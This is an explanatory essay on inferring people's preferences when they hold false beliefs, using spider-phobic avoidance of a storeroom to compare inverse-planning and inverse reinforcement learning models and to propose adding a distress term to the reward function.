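# Inferring Preferences from People with False Beliefs: Separating Imagined Danger from Real Distress

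## Phobic avoidance as a problem for preference inference

Preference inference means working out what someone values from their choices, statements or reactions. Economists use it to predict how people will respond to a new tax. Computer scientists use it so that software can act for a person without anyone having to write down that person's goals. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that estimated the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16 to 24%.

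Much of this work relies on people's choices because, as Gorman (2022) points out, people often don't state what they really want. But inferring values from actions assumes that people decide rationally, and often they don't.

Phobias strain that assumption. Suppose someone keeps their tools in a storeroom where a few harmless spiders live. The tools would be useful to them, but they hardly ever go in, and they borrow the neighbour's drill instead. An observer who wants to help has to decide what to conclude from the avoidance, and could easily get it wrong in two ways.

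One option is to take the behaviour at face value and record a basic dislike of storerooms, like another person's dislike of olives. That record would predict the person's behaviour very well, but good prediction isn't enough. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every cigarette and still miss what the smoker values. Similarly, if the spiders left the storeroom, this person would stop avoiding it, whereas someone who really disliked storerooms would still stay away. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) makes the general point that standard methods assume people's expectations of what their actions will do match what those actions really do, and so learn the wrong values when they don't match.

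Acting on the wrong record also makes it harder to correct. According to the review *Avoidance learning*, avoiding something when there is no real threat can keep people from information that would ease their anxiety. An assistant that steered this person around every storeroom would help maintain the fear.

The other mistake is to dismiss the avoidance as an error. An observer might reason that because the spiders are harmless and the tools are useful, the person must "really" want to go in, so it would help to send them. But the person would be terrified while looking for a drill, so sending them in would make their afternoon much worse, even though the observer is right about the spiders.

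### The feared event, the fear and the avoidance

Both mistakes are easy to make because the word "phobia" doesn't distinguish between three things. The first is the feared event, which is whatever the person thinks might happen, such as a bite or a spider running up a sleeve. The second is the fear itself, which is unpleasant whether or not the event ever happens. The third is the avoidance, which is usually all that an observer sees.

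The World Health Organization's definition of specific phobia, reproduced in Find-A-Code's *6B03 Specific phobia* (2026), separates fear from avoidance. It describes a marked fear of particular objects or situations, out of proportion to the actual danger, which the person either avoids or endures with intense fear. Someone who walks into the storeroom every time and suffers every time would therefore look like someone with no phobia to a method that uses only choices as data. Specific phobias are not rare. *The efficacy of augmented reality exposure therapy*, a trial of a treatment for spider phobia, cites a lifetime rate of 7.4% for specific phobias across 22 countries, and a rate of 3.5% for spider phobia at any one time.

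A diagnosis doesn't show what the person believes, either. The older edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual required patients to recognise that their fear was excessive or unreasonable. The current edition, DSM-5, no longer does, and requires instead that the fear be out of proportion to the danger, as the *Canadian clinical practice guidelines for the management of anxiety* explain. So the diagnosis can apply both to someone convinced that the spider will bite and to someone who knows it won't.

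How much a person avoids something is only a loose indicator of how much they fear it. *Putting the "mental" back in "mental disorders"* (Taschereau-Dumouchel, Michel and colleagues, 2022) reviews decades of research in which people's reports of fear, their behaviour and their bodily responses diverge. The highest estimate it cites is that reports share 27 to 28% of their variance with the other measures. Beta-blockers can calm a racing heart and trembling hands without necessarily changing how anxious the person feels. When avoidance succeeds, people tend to report less fear, but they can keep avoiding what they feared for a long time.

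That last finding bears directly on the storeroom. A person who hasn't gone near the place in years may be quite calm about it. The calm depends on their staying out, so it is poor evidence about how they would feel inside. There is also a complication that the simple models below leave out: some avoidance is habit, which may no longer track either what the person believes or what they feel. (Researchers disagree about what to make of the mismatch between measures. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues hold that only self-report is a valid measure of fear as an experience, while others regard self-report as the noisiest reading of a single underlying state. On either view, nobody can read the size of the fear straight off the avoidance.)

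In Munich, Binder, Pöhlchen and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment close to the storeroom example, reported in *Facing Your Fear in Immersive Virtual Reality*. Thirty-one women, 15 of them with spider phobia, wore goggles and carried books from a counter to a shelf in a virtual lobby. One path led past a spider and the other past a turtle. In the later trials the experimenters moved the books, so that avoiding the spider sometimes meant taking the longer path. Almost half of the phobic women still avoided the spider every time, while none of the other women did.

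The phobic women knew that the virtual spider could not bite them, and said afterwards that they had managed to touch it, in a later task, because it wasn't real. Yet they showed strong fear. Taken alone, this suggests fear and avoidance without a belief in danger. But the women also touched the spider much faster on the second attempt, and explained that by then they "knew" what it was doing. So they had apparently expected it to do something, which fits with surveys in which people with spider phobia often expect the animal to come at them or jump on them. With so few participants and only an informal interview, it is hard to say how much of the avoidance came from that expectation and how much from a fear that needed no expectation.

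### Rewards, beliefs and noisy choices

Stating the problem exactly takes a little notation.

A *reward function* gives a numerical score for how good or bad each outcome or experience is for the person. $R(s)$ is the score of ending up in situation $s$. Mathematically, the fear itself can have a score, just as external things like drills and bites can.

A *belief* is the probability $\hat{p}(s)$ that a person assigns to $s$, and $p(s)$ is the true probability. A belief about danger counts as false here when $\hat{p}(\text{harm})$ is far from $p(\text{harm})$.

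The person's *world model* is the full set of such beliefs, including beliefs about what their actions will lead to. For these beliefs about actions, $\hat{p}(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the person gives to ending up in situation $s'$ after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) gives the example of someone who looks for a misplaced phone in several places that make no sense to an onlooker. Because of a faulty memory, the person is wrong about where the phone might be, but the search is sensible given what they believe.

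Rewards and beliefs together give the value of an action by the person's own lights. In a one-off choice this is the average reward, weighted by what the person expects to happen:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s'} \hat{p}(s' \mid s, a)\, R(s')$$

*Softmax choice* is the assumption that people take better options more often, but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

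$$P(a) \propto e^{\alpha V(a)}$$

The number $\alpha$ is the sensitivity. At zero the person chooses at random, and as it grows they come closer to always picking what they think best. AI researchers often call this assumption Boltzmann rationality. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) grant that it is useful and has attractive mathematical properties. But they object that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways, which random noise can't represent, and the storeroom example will support their objection.

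*Inverse planning* runs all of this backwards. Planning takes a goal and produces a plan, and inverse planning takes a plan and infers the goal, as *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) puts it. When beliefs are uncertain as well, the method has to infer both at once:

$$P(R, \hat{p} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid R, \hat{p})\, P(R, \hat{p})$$

The observer considers each combination of rewards and beliefs that the person might have, and multiplies the probability of the observed actions under that combination by how plausible the combination was to begin with. The combinations that score highest are the best explanations of the behaviour, and there may be several.

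### The storeroom in numbers

These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Going into the storeroom brings the person a benefit of 10, because they get their tools, and staying out brings 0. The true probability that a visit ends in harm is 0.001. The person's sensitivity is 0.2, and an observer who has watched them a great many times finds that they go in 4.7% of the time.

Under softmax choice, a percentage like this converts directly into a difference in value. Rawat and Rust give the general relation: the logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities equals the difference between the values of the two options (in units where the sensitivity is 1). With a sensitivity of 0.2 the observer has to divide by 0.2 at the end:

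$$V(\text{enter}) - V(\text{stay out}) = \frac{1}{0.2}\ln\frac{0.047}{0.953} \approx \frac{-3.0}{0.2} = -15$$

Staying out is worth 0, so going in is worth −15 to this person. But the tools alone are worth +10. Something worth 25 must be pulling the other way:

$$10 - 25 = -15$$

The deterrent of 25 depends on the sensitivity. If the sensitivity were 0.1, the same 4.7% would put the value of going in at −30 and the deterrent at 40. The sensitivity is given in the storeroom case, but a real observer would have to estimate it from choices that don't involve spiders and hope that it carries over.

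Random error by someone who wants to go in cannot account for the 25. With a sensitivity of 0.2, someone who valued going in at the full 10 would go in about 88% of the time. Making their choices more erratic would bring that figure down towards 50% but never below it, so noise alone cannot explain why a person stays out 19 times in 20. Evans and colleagues warn that an observer who treats a systematic deviation as noise will misread the preferences behind it.

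The real risk also can't account for the 25. At the true probability of 0.001, the feared event would need a score of −25,000 for its expected harm to reach 25. That is 2,500 times the benefit of a visit, which is absurdly large for anything a harmless spider could do. Either the person believes the feared event is much more likely than it is, or the 25 includes something besides expected harm.

Possible sources of the 25 include an exaggerated expectation of harm, the dread that comes with that expectation, fear at the sight of a spider regardless of what the person believes, and a plain dislike of the room. Which of these it is matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help. If the whole 25 comes from overestimating the danger, the deterrent almost disappears once the person learns the truth, and each visit is worth nearly the full 10. If the whole 25 is fear that they would feel in the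 storeroom no matter what anyone told them, sending them in brings a benefit of 10 but causes 25 in distress.

Between these extremes, the break-even point is 10. If more than 10 of the 25 is fear that the person would still feel when they went in, the visit leaves them worse off, even if the spiders are harmless. (This assumes that the fear turns out about as bad as they expect, which it may not.) So an observer needs to know roughly how the 25 divides between false belief and real distress, but so far can infer only the total from the person's choices. Can a model assign part of the 25 to each, and on what evidence?

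## Modelling a person whose picture of the world is wrong

Most methods for inferring preferences can't attribute any of the 25 to a false belief, because they assume that the person has none. Economists call this assumption *rational expectations*, meaning that the probabilities a person believes match the real ones. Rawat and Rust warn that the assumption may be dubious, and point out that newer methods that never model the environment still depend on it. In the storeroom, it would fix the believed chance of harm at the true 0.001, so the observer would have to explain the avoidance by a bite worth −25,000 or by a basic dislike of the room.

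To drop the assumption, the observer has to decide whether the person might be wrong about how things are now, what their actions will do, or what to conclude from new evidence.

### Three places to put the error

Suppose the feared event is a bite, and a bite would be worth −50 to the person. Multiplying the 50 by how likely the person thinks a bite is gives the *harm term*, which is the part of the deterrent that comes from expected harm. It reaches 25 when the person puts the chance of a bite at 0.5. (Leave the fear itself aside for now.) That 0.5 combines two kinds of belief:

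$$\hat{p}(\text{harm} \mid \text{enter}) = \sum_{s} \hat{p}(s)\,\hat{p}(\text{harm} \mid s, \text{enter})$$

Here $s$ ranges over the possible current states of the storeroom. $\hat{p}(s)$ is how likely the person thinks state $s$ is, and the last factor is how likely they think a bite would be if they walked in while the storeroom was in that state.

Two people can both put the probability of a spider bite at 0.5 when they enter a room, but make different mistakes. One thinks there is a 50% chance that a dangerous spider has moved in, and that it would certainly bite them. This person is wrong about the present state of the room. The other knows that only house spiders live there, but is wrong about what walking in leads to, expecting a spider to run up their sleeve and bite them on half of their visits. Many people with spider phobia seem closer to the second person, given how often they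 expect a spider to come at them.

Both of these people go in 4.7% of the time, but they need different news. An expert who identified the spiders would reassure the person who fears an intruder. The person who expects an attack already knows what the spiders are, and would have to see how they behave when somebody walks in. (The line between the two mistakes is partly bookkeeping. A modeller could write "these spiders attack people" as a belief about what entering leads to, or as a belief about a hidden trait that the spiders have now.)

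Mistakes in updating only show up over time. Suppose someone is 99% sure that half of all visits to the storeroom end in harm, and gives a 1% chance to the true rate, which is one visit in a thousand. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from new evidence, gives the amount their belief should change after each calm visit. A calm visit is about twice as likely if the room is safe, so it roughly halves the odds of danger. Ten calm visits should take those odds from 99 to 1 down to about 1 to 10. The person should then put the chance of harm on the next visit at about 0.045, which cuts the harm term from 25 to a little over 2 and makes going in worth nearly 8.

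So a false belief doesn't explain by itself why a phobia lasts. The person might rarely see evidence against the belief, because they go in only 4.7% of the time. Or they might go in and learn nothing, because they treat every calm visit as a lucky escape or soon forget it. That would be an error in updating, and it may not be unique to phobias. Rawat and Rust mention laboratory experiments by Mu and colleagues (2025) in which people's beliefs departed from Bayes' rule.

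### A false belief about the present: the closed noodle shop

The model that Evans and colleagues built in the mid-2010s puts the error in the person's picture of how things are now. It describes a simulated person, or *agent*, by five things:

$$\theta = (p(s),\, U,\, Y,\, k,\, \alpha)$$

- $p(s)$ is what the agent believes at the start about the state of the world.
- $U$ is the utility function, which is another name for the reward function.
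- $\alpha$ is the sensitivity from the softmax rule.
- $k$ sets how steeply the agent discounts the future. An outcome $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value, so with $k = 1$ a meal one step away counts for half.
- $Y$ is the agent's type. Some agents don't discount at all. Of those that do, "naive" ones fail to foresee that a temptation will pull harder when they get close to it, and "sophisticated" ones plan around it.

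The agent then acts one step at a time. It makes an observation $o$ and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$p(s \mid o) \propto p(s)\,p(o \mid s)$$

Next it works out the expected utility of each action, averaging over the states it thinks possible and adding what it expects to gain later on. Leaving out the discounting, this is:

$$EU[a] = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s \mid o)}\big[\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\,(EU[a'])\,\big]$$

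where $a'$ is the agent's next action. Finally it chooses by the softmax rule, with $EU[a]$ as the value of each action.

An observer who has watched a sequence of actions then uses inverse planning, with all five components as unknowns:

$$P(\theta \mid a_{0:T}) \propto P(a_{0:T} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Before seeing anything, the observer treats all values of each component within fixed limits as equally likely. A program then scores a grid of combinations of beliefs, utilities, discount rates and noise levels.

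In this model the agent revises its beliefs perfectly, so it can be wrong about the facts only if it started with the wrong beliefs or hasn't seen enough evidence. An agent that starts out nearly sure of something false will need a lot of evidence to change its mind, and one that starts out certain will never change it.

The paper's main example of a false belief is set on a small street map with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. A character takes a longer route than necessary and eats at the Vegetarian Cafe. The route avoids a Donut Store, so the character may have been trying to avoid temptation. They may also have been wandering more or less at random. But the route also passes the Noodle Shop, which is closed, so they may have wanted noodles, not known it was closed until they got there, and settled for the cafe.

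Some invented numbers show how the model weighs this last explanation. Say a meal at the cafe is worth 5, the long route costs 2 in extra walking, and the sensitivity is 1. Noodles are worth either 10 or 5 to the character, who thinks the shop is open with probability 0.9 or 0.1. Temptation plays no part. The short route is then worth 5. If the character puts the chance that the shop is open at $q$ and values noodles at $N$, the long route is worth:

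$$qN + (1-q)\times 5 - 2$$

The observer starts by giving each of the four combinations a probability of 25%, and then sees the character take the long route.

| Value of noodles | Believed chance that the shop is open | Value of the long route | Chance of taking it | Probability after seeing the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 7.5 | 92% | 69% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 18% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 3 | 12% | 9% |
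| 5 | 0.1 | 3 | 12% | 9% |

The observer is now 82% sure that the character prefers noodles, even though the character never ate any. An observer who assumed that everyone knew about the closure would have learned nothing about this preference, because someone who knows that the shop is closed has a 12% chance of taking the long route whether or not they prefer noodles. That observer would have to attribute the walk to chance.

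The full model shows the same pattern. Evans and colleagues found that if the agent strongly expects the shop to be open, the model fits the walk best when the agent also values noodles highly. If the agent doesn't expect it to be open, the value of noodles makes no difference to the fit.

In the storeroom example, the person is wrong about something bad instead of something good. The observer never sees a bite, just as nobody sees the character eat noodles, and has to infer how much the person would mind being bitten from a choice that also depends on how likely they think a bite is. A believed chance of 0.5 and a bite worth −50 give a harm term of 25, and so do a believed chance of 0.05 and a bite worth −500.

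### Do onlookers agree with the model?

Evans and colleagues checked their model against people's judgements. In one experiment they asked people to explain a walk in their own words, without telling them anything about the character's tastes or knowledge. Forty people saw the long walk past the closed Noodle Shop. Another 31 saw a walk in which the character sets off towards the Vegetarian Cafe but stops at a Donut Store on the way, although another Donut Store was closer to the start.

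The researchers matched the answers to properties of the model. For example, explanations in which the character wrongly believed that the Noodle Shop was open corresponded to a believed chance above 0.85. For each walk, the same three properties scored highest in people's answers and in the model. This is a lenient test, because there were only four properties. Explanations based on false beliefs or plain preferences scored higher than those based on temptation. In the model, this is because temptation produces these walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

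In another experiment, the model's number was closer to people's judgments, although the experiment tested temptation and not false belief. Fifty people saw a character choose the Donut Store twice and the Vegetarian Cafe once, and judged which the character really preferred. The cafe was the answer for 54% of them, and the model gave it a probability of 0.59. A version of the model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts, because the character had mostly eaten those. But the 54% is a share of people and the 0.59 is one model's degree of confidence, so there is no strong reason to expect them to be equal. The paper also gives a margin of error of 7 points either way, so the people may have been evenly split.

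A model's agreement with onlookers doesn't show that its inference is true. The character on the map had no real tastes to infer. With a real person, the onlookers and the model could easily make the same mistake. People who had never feared a spider might all agree that the person outside the storeroom just doesn't like storerooms. Evans and colleagues said that finding a better standard than human judgement was a priority for further work.

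### A false belief about what actions do

A few years later, Reddy and colleagues put the error in the person's beliefs about what their actions lead to. Their method assumes that people act sensibly given those beliefs. In a task with many steps, the value of an action includes everything the person expects to follow from it:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat{p}(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}$$

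$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $V(s)$ is the value of being in situation $s$, and $\gamma$ is a discount on the future. The person chooses by the softmax rule, using $Q$ as the value. Standard methods put the real probabilities into this equation in place of $\hat{p}$ and solve for the rewards $R$. Reddy and colleagues instead took tasks where they already knew $R$ and searched for the beliefs $\hat{p}$ that made the person's actions most likely.

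A person's choice of actions is evidence of what they expected to happen. If someone keeps firing a spacecraft's engine too late, they probably expected the craft to fall more slowly. A record of what happened after each action isn't enough to infer these beliefs, because the outcome often differs from what the person expected.

A person's beliefs are much easier to infer when their rewards are known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which Anderson and colleagues (2025) could work out what servers believed about their chances because they could reasonably assume that the servers wanted to win the game. Reddy and colleagues say that their method could in principle work without known rewards, but that in practice not knowing them usually made the correct beliefs too hard to learn.

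Even when the rewards are known, a single task isn't enough to infer someone's beliefs. If an observer only sees someone walk to one place, a belief that every step leads straight there would explain everything they do. So the method uses several tasks with different goals and looks for one set of beliefs that fits them all. It can also start by assuming that any result the person expects from an action is one that some available action could really produce. This assumption helped when the simulated person made the same mistake everywhere, but less reliably when the mistakes varied from place to place.

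The researchers first tested the method on simulated people whose false beliefs they had chosen. One simulated person moved around a grid of 49 squares with a wrong idea of which button did what. The method's estimates became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. Another simulated person believed that inertia didn't exist, and so kept overshooting the target or flying out of bounds when steering an object. The method correctly recovered this belief.

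Reddy and colleagues then tried to learn unknown rewards on the grid. A standard method failed when it assumed correct beliefs, but succeeded when given the false beliefs they had inferred from other tasks. A third approach, which estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

In a test on real people, 12 players tried Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a separate task, and the rules of the game determined the rewards. The players crashed often. Their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game, and according to the method, this was roughly the game they thought they were playing.

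The researchers used this result to help players. Whenever a player pressed a button, the software inferred what the player expected to happen and took the action that would come closest to that in the real game. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in varying order. With help, they landed successfully far more often and crashed far less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

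This is good evidence that the help worked, but weaker evidence that the method found what the players believed, because nobody knows their real beliefs. The help also cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and a slower spacecraft may be easier to land whatever the player believes.

Phobias would be harder to model in at least two ways. The players all seem to have made the same mistake. The researchers trained the software on earlier players before it helped the next one, and found that each player's own games led to the same model. People who fear spiders, however, may well expect quite different things from one another. The method also assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same while the observer watches. That is reasonable for someone who has practised with a set of controls, but not for someone whose treatment is meant to change what they expect.

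The most serious difficulty is the assumption that the rewards are known. They are known in a game because the rules define success, but no rules define how bad it is for a particular person to be near a spider.

### Estimating the reward and the belief together

If the observer knows neither the rewards nor the beliefs, they can try to estimate both at once. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set this out as a problem with three unknowns: the agent's rewards, what the agent believes its actions do, and what they really do. (*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the machine-learning name for inferring rewards from behaviour, and *dynamics* means the rules by which actions lead to outcomes.)

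One method learns about the world from people's choices as well as from the results of those choices. In a test, a simulated agent crossed a satellite map of forest and open ground. A step in the intended direction succeeded 80% of the time in the open but only 30% among the trees. If the agent keeps walking round a forest, that is evidence that the forest is hard to cross, even if the observer has rarely seen it try. The method estimated both the rewards and the terrain more accurately than two existing methods, especially when it had few examples.

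The storeroom case needs exactly this kind of reasoning from avoidance. But the agent in the experiment knew the terrain completely, and the method relied on this by treating the agent's beliefs and the truth as one unknown. So Herman and colleagues allowed for false beliefs in their equations but didn't test whether the method could detect one.

Letting beliefs differ from the truth creates a new problem. An agent may go somewhere because the place is valuable, or because it wrongly thinks that the place leads to something valuable. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an observer can't tell these apart without some further assumption. The one they add is about how accurate the agent's beliefs probably are:

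$$\ln P(\hat{p}) = \lambda \sum \ln \hat{p}(s' \mid s, a) + \text{constant}$$

The sum runs over the actual outcome of each observed action. A belief gets a higher starting probability if those outcomes were likely under it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this effect. When $\lambda$ is large, the observer assumes that the agent is nearly always right about the world, but when it is close to zero, the observer treats almost any belief as plausible.

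The method was tested with three values of $\lambda$ on a grid of 25 squares, where an agent with correct beliefs walked from one corner to the opposite one, which held all the reward. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or 10, the method put a little over 40% of the reward in that corner and most of the rest next to it. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, it put only 21% there and gave some to squares a long way off. It also inferred that the agent believed in diagonal moves, which the grid didn't allow, and these tended to point towards the goal. So when the method was nearly unconstrained, it attributed optimistic false beliefs to an agent that had none.

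In the storeroom, the observer might attribute pessimistic beliefs to the person that they don't hold. A large $\lambda$ limits this by making the observer confident that the person is right about the world. That suits the skilled simulated robots on which Wei and colleagues also tested their method, where the method beat its competitors in six of nine settings. But for someone with a phobia, a large $\lambda$ would pull the believed chance of harm back towards 0.001 and the value of a bite towards −25,000. A small $\lambda$ would avoid this but leave the observer free to invent beliefs. Wei and colleagues left the question of what to assume about biased people to future work.

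### An error in how beliefs change

In the model of Zhu and colleagues, the person reasons correctly and chooses well, but relies on a damaged memory of what they have seen. The one unknown is their rate of forgetting, also written $\theta$, which is the probability at every step that each memory of an important object turns into a blank.

They tested the model in a simulated T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm of the T holds the prize, so the agent has to look at the object, remember it and walk to the matching arm. With perfect memory, it looks once and goes straight to the prize. With $\theta$ at 0.4, it looks several times to be safe. At 0.7, it sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. At 1, it guesses without looking. An onlooker who knew nothing about the agent's memory might think the extra trips showed confusion or a liking for the bottom room.

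The method infers $\theta$ from behaviour by keeping many guesses, each of which pairs a value of $\theta$ with versions of what the agent might currently remember. Whenever the agent moves, the method gives more weight to the guesses under which that move was likely. After 100 steps, the average error was 0.0087 (standard error 0.0035) on the scale from 0 to 1. The error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and by 95% after 78. In one run, the method at first couldn't distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because the two levels of forgetting often led to the same moves.

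These errors are very small, but the test favoured the method. The simulated agent forgot exactly as the method assumed, and its true $\theta$ was always one of eleven evenly spaced values for which the researchers had already worked out the best behaviour. They used the maze's own reward to do this, so the method was also given the agent's goal. The results show that the method can find $\theta$ when everything else is known. No people took part, and Zhu and colleagues accept that their model of memory is probably too simple for realistic agents.

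This kind of forgetting could keep a phobia going, but only if the person in the storeroom started out afraid or forgot calm visits faster than bad ones. Losing their memories of calm visits would only return them to whatever they believed before those visits. The published model doesn't make calm visits fade faster than bad ones, though a modeller could add this.

### More recent methods

Some newer work avoids assuming a particular kind of error. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) argue that real people show many kinds of error at once, including some that nobody has modelled. They train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards, so that it learns how the two are related. The network came close to the best possible score on an earlier benchmark of flawed behaviour and did well on simulated robot-arm tasks.

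This method requires somebody to supply the true rewards for the training examples, and the examples have to resemble the behaviour the network will later be applied to. For phobias, that would mean already knowing what many frightened people value, including how bad the fear itself is for them. The network also outputs only a reward function. It might give the right value for a visit to the storeroom without showing whether the person was wrong about the spiders, which an observer would need to know before deciding whether to tell them anything.

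Other researchers have continued to model beliefs and errors explicitly. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) uses a language model to infer a person's changing beliefs from what they see and do, without training on a record of what the person actually believed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies much the same approach as Evans and colleagues to AI systems' choices in repeated games. It jointly estimates a system's preferences and how imperfectly it acts on them, taking the rules of the game and the partner's strategy as given.

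In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who aren't perfectly rational, or on telling whether such people hold irrational beliefs or can't work out the best choice.

### Where the fear would go

None of the models of false belief described above has a term for distress. Evans and colleagues write the reward as $U(s,a)$, a function of the state of the world and the action. Herman and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues do the same with $R(s,a)$, and Reddy and colleagues add the next state. In their examples, the state includes things like where the agent is standing, how fast a spacecraft is falling or whether a shop is open, but not how anybody feels.

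The restaurant example comes closest to modelling a feeling. Evans and colleagues give each restaurant one utility on arrival and another a moment later, so a donut can be tempting at first and disappointing afterwards. But both utilities depend on the restaurant, not on whether the character walks in relaxed or terrified.

Leaving out distress would distort what these methods conclude about the storeroom. Suppose 15 of the 25 is fear and only 10 is expected harm. If a bite is worth −50, the person believes the chance of harm is 0.2. A method that takes the −50 as known but doesn't model fear would attribute the whole 25 to expected harm and infer a belief of 0.5.

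It would also get the value of a visit wrong. Once the observer replaces the person's false belief with the true probability, the model gives a visit a value of $10 - 0.001 \times 50 = 9.95$, no matter how frightened the person would be while looking for the drill.

Some kinds of fear look easy to add to the model. If the mere sight of a spider upsets someone, a modeller can treat "in a room with a spider" as a bad state in itself, and any of these reward functions could represent that. Dread that grows with the believed chance of a bite is harder to represent, because it depends on the person's beliefs as well as on what is in the room, and none of these reward functions takes beliefs as an input.

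## Adding distress to the reward function

A reward function that covers distress has two parts. One scores what happens to the person, such as finding the drill or getting a bite. The other scores how frightened they are in the meantime:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}}(s') - D$$

The *distress term*, $-D$, is the negative reward for the fear itself, whether or not the feared event happens. It uses the same units as everything else in the storeroom case. The difficulty is deciding what $D$ depends on.

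### Three ways to write the distress term

A modeller could treat being afraid as a state. "In the storeroom and calm" and "in the storeroom and terrified" would then be different situations with different scores. If terror has a score of −20 and the person expects to be terrified on three visits out of four, their expected distress is 15. This approach needs no new equations and can also describe someone who is wrong about how frightened they will be. But a reward on being afraid doesn't specify what causes the fear, so the modeller can't use it to predict whether the person would calm down if an expert identified the spiders.

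Another way is to make distress depend on what the person believes:

$$D = k\,\hat{p}(\text{harm})$$

This is *belief-driven distress*, which rises and falls with the believed probability of harm. With $k = 150$, someone who puts the chance of harm at 0.10 suffers distress of 15. If they came to believe the true figure of 0.001, their distress would drop to 0.15. Distress needn't be proportional to the believed probability, and might rise steeply at first and then level off.

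Distress might instead depend on a cue, such as seeing a spider or thinking about one:

$$D = \begin{cases} c & \text{if the cue is present} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This *cue-driven distress* doesn't depend on the person's beliefs about danger. Someone with $c = 15$ suffers distress of 15 at the sight of a house spider even if they are very confident that it can't hurt them. Moving the spiders would reduce this person's distress, but teaching them facts about spiders wouldn't.

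Modellers can also combine these by treating fear as a state that both beliefs and cues make more likely. Some people may have plenty of each.

### Feelings while the outcome is still unknown

In standard expected utility theory, beliefs only weight the possible outcomes, so two people who leave the storeroom unbitten, each with a drill, have done equally well, even if one of them spent the whole visit expecting a bite.

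Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended the theory to include what people feel before they know how things will turn out. A simple version for the storeroom would be:

$$V(\text{enter}) = \sum_{s'} \hat{p}(s' \mid \text{enter})\,R_{\text{outcome}}(s') \;-\; D(\hat{p})$$

The person's belief now appears twice. They use it to weigh the outcomes, and it determines how frightened they are while they wait to find out.

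Caplin and Leahy show that such feelings can make people inconsistent over time. Suppose the person dreads a visit only on the day before it. On Friday, they consider going in on Sunday. They expect harm worth 8 and a Saturday of dread worth 17, so the visit looks worth 10 − 8 − 17 = −15 and they decide against it. By Sunday, Saturday is over, so its dread no longer counts and the visit looks worth 10 − 8 = +2. They may now want to go in, although they have learned nothing new about spiders. An observer who saw only Sunday's decision would miss the dread.

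In *Anticipatory Utility*, Caplin recalls that many theorists thought it was against the rules to model forces like fear, because they affect ordinary choices only indirectly. For example, if someone would lie awake worrying about the spiders whether or not they planned to go in, the worry would lower the value of both options equally and have no effect on their choice. Caplin answers that the same argument would rule out modelling utility and beliefs. That is a good reason to include fear in the model, but it doesn't provide a way to measure it.

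The issue matters most when someone has to decide what to tell a badly informed person, because news can change how people feel as well as what they do. Caplin and Leahy later showed in *The supply of information by a concerned expert* (2004) that when beliefs affect utility directly, the usual utility function, based on people's choices, can't determine how much an expert should tell them.

### Planning with rewards that depend on beliefs

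Computer scientists have a ready-made way to put beliefs into a reward function. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a model of an agent that can't see the true state of the world, and so plans using probabilities that it updates as it goes along. Normally its rewards depend only on the true state and its actions. In a ρ-POMDP (ρ is the Greek letter rho), it can also get a reward for having a particular belief. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, credit the idea to Araya-López and colleagues and write the agent's aim as:

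$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t, a_t) + \rho(b_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's plan, $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards, $b_t$ is what the agent believes at time $t$, and $\rho(b_t)$ is the reward for believing it. Setting $\rho = -D$ would penalize the agent for its fear at every step.

Designers usually use $\rho$ to reward an agent for becoming less uncertain, for instance so that an inspection robot will look for faults, rather than to represent feelings. They normally have to choose by hand how much to weight this reward against others, but Cooper and Velasquez derive a weight of exactly 1 for information gained, provided that it's measured in a standard unit. There is no such derivation for fear. How many minutes of terror a drill is worth depends on the person, so an observer would have to learn it from them.

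Making distress proportional to the believed probability has a surprising consequence. Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, points out that a ρ-POMDP turns back into an ordinary POMDP whenever the reward has this form:

$$\rho(b, a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\, r(s, a)$$

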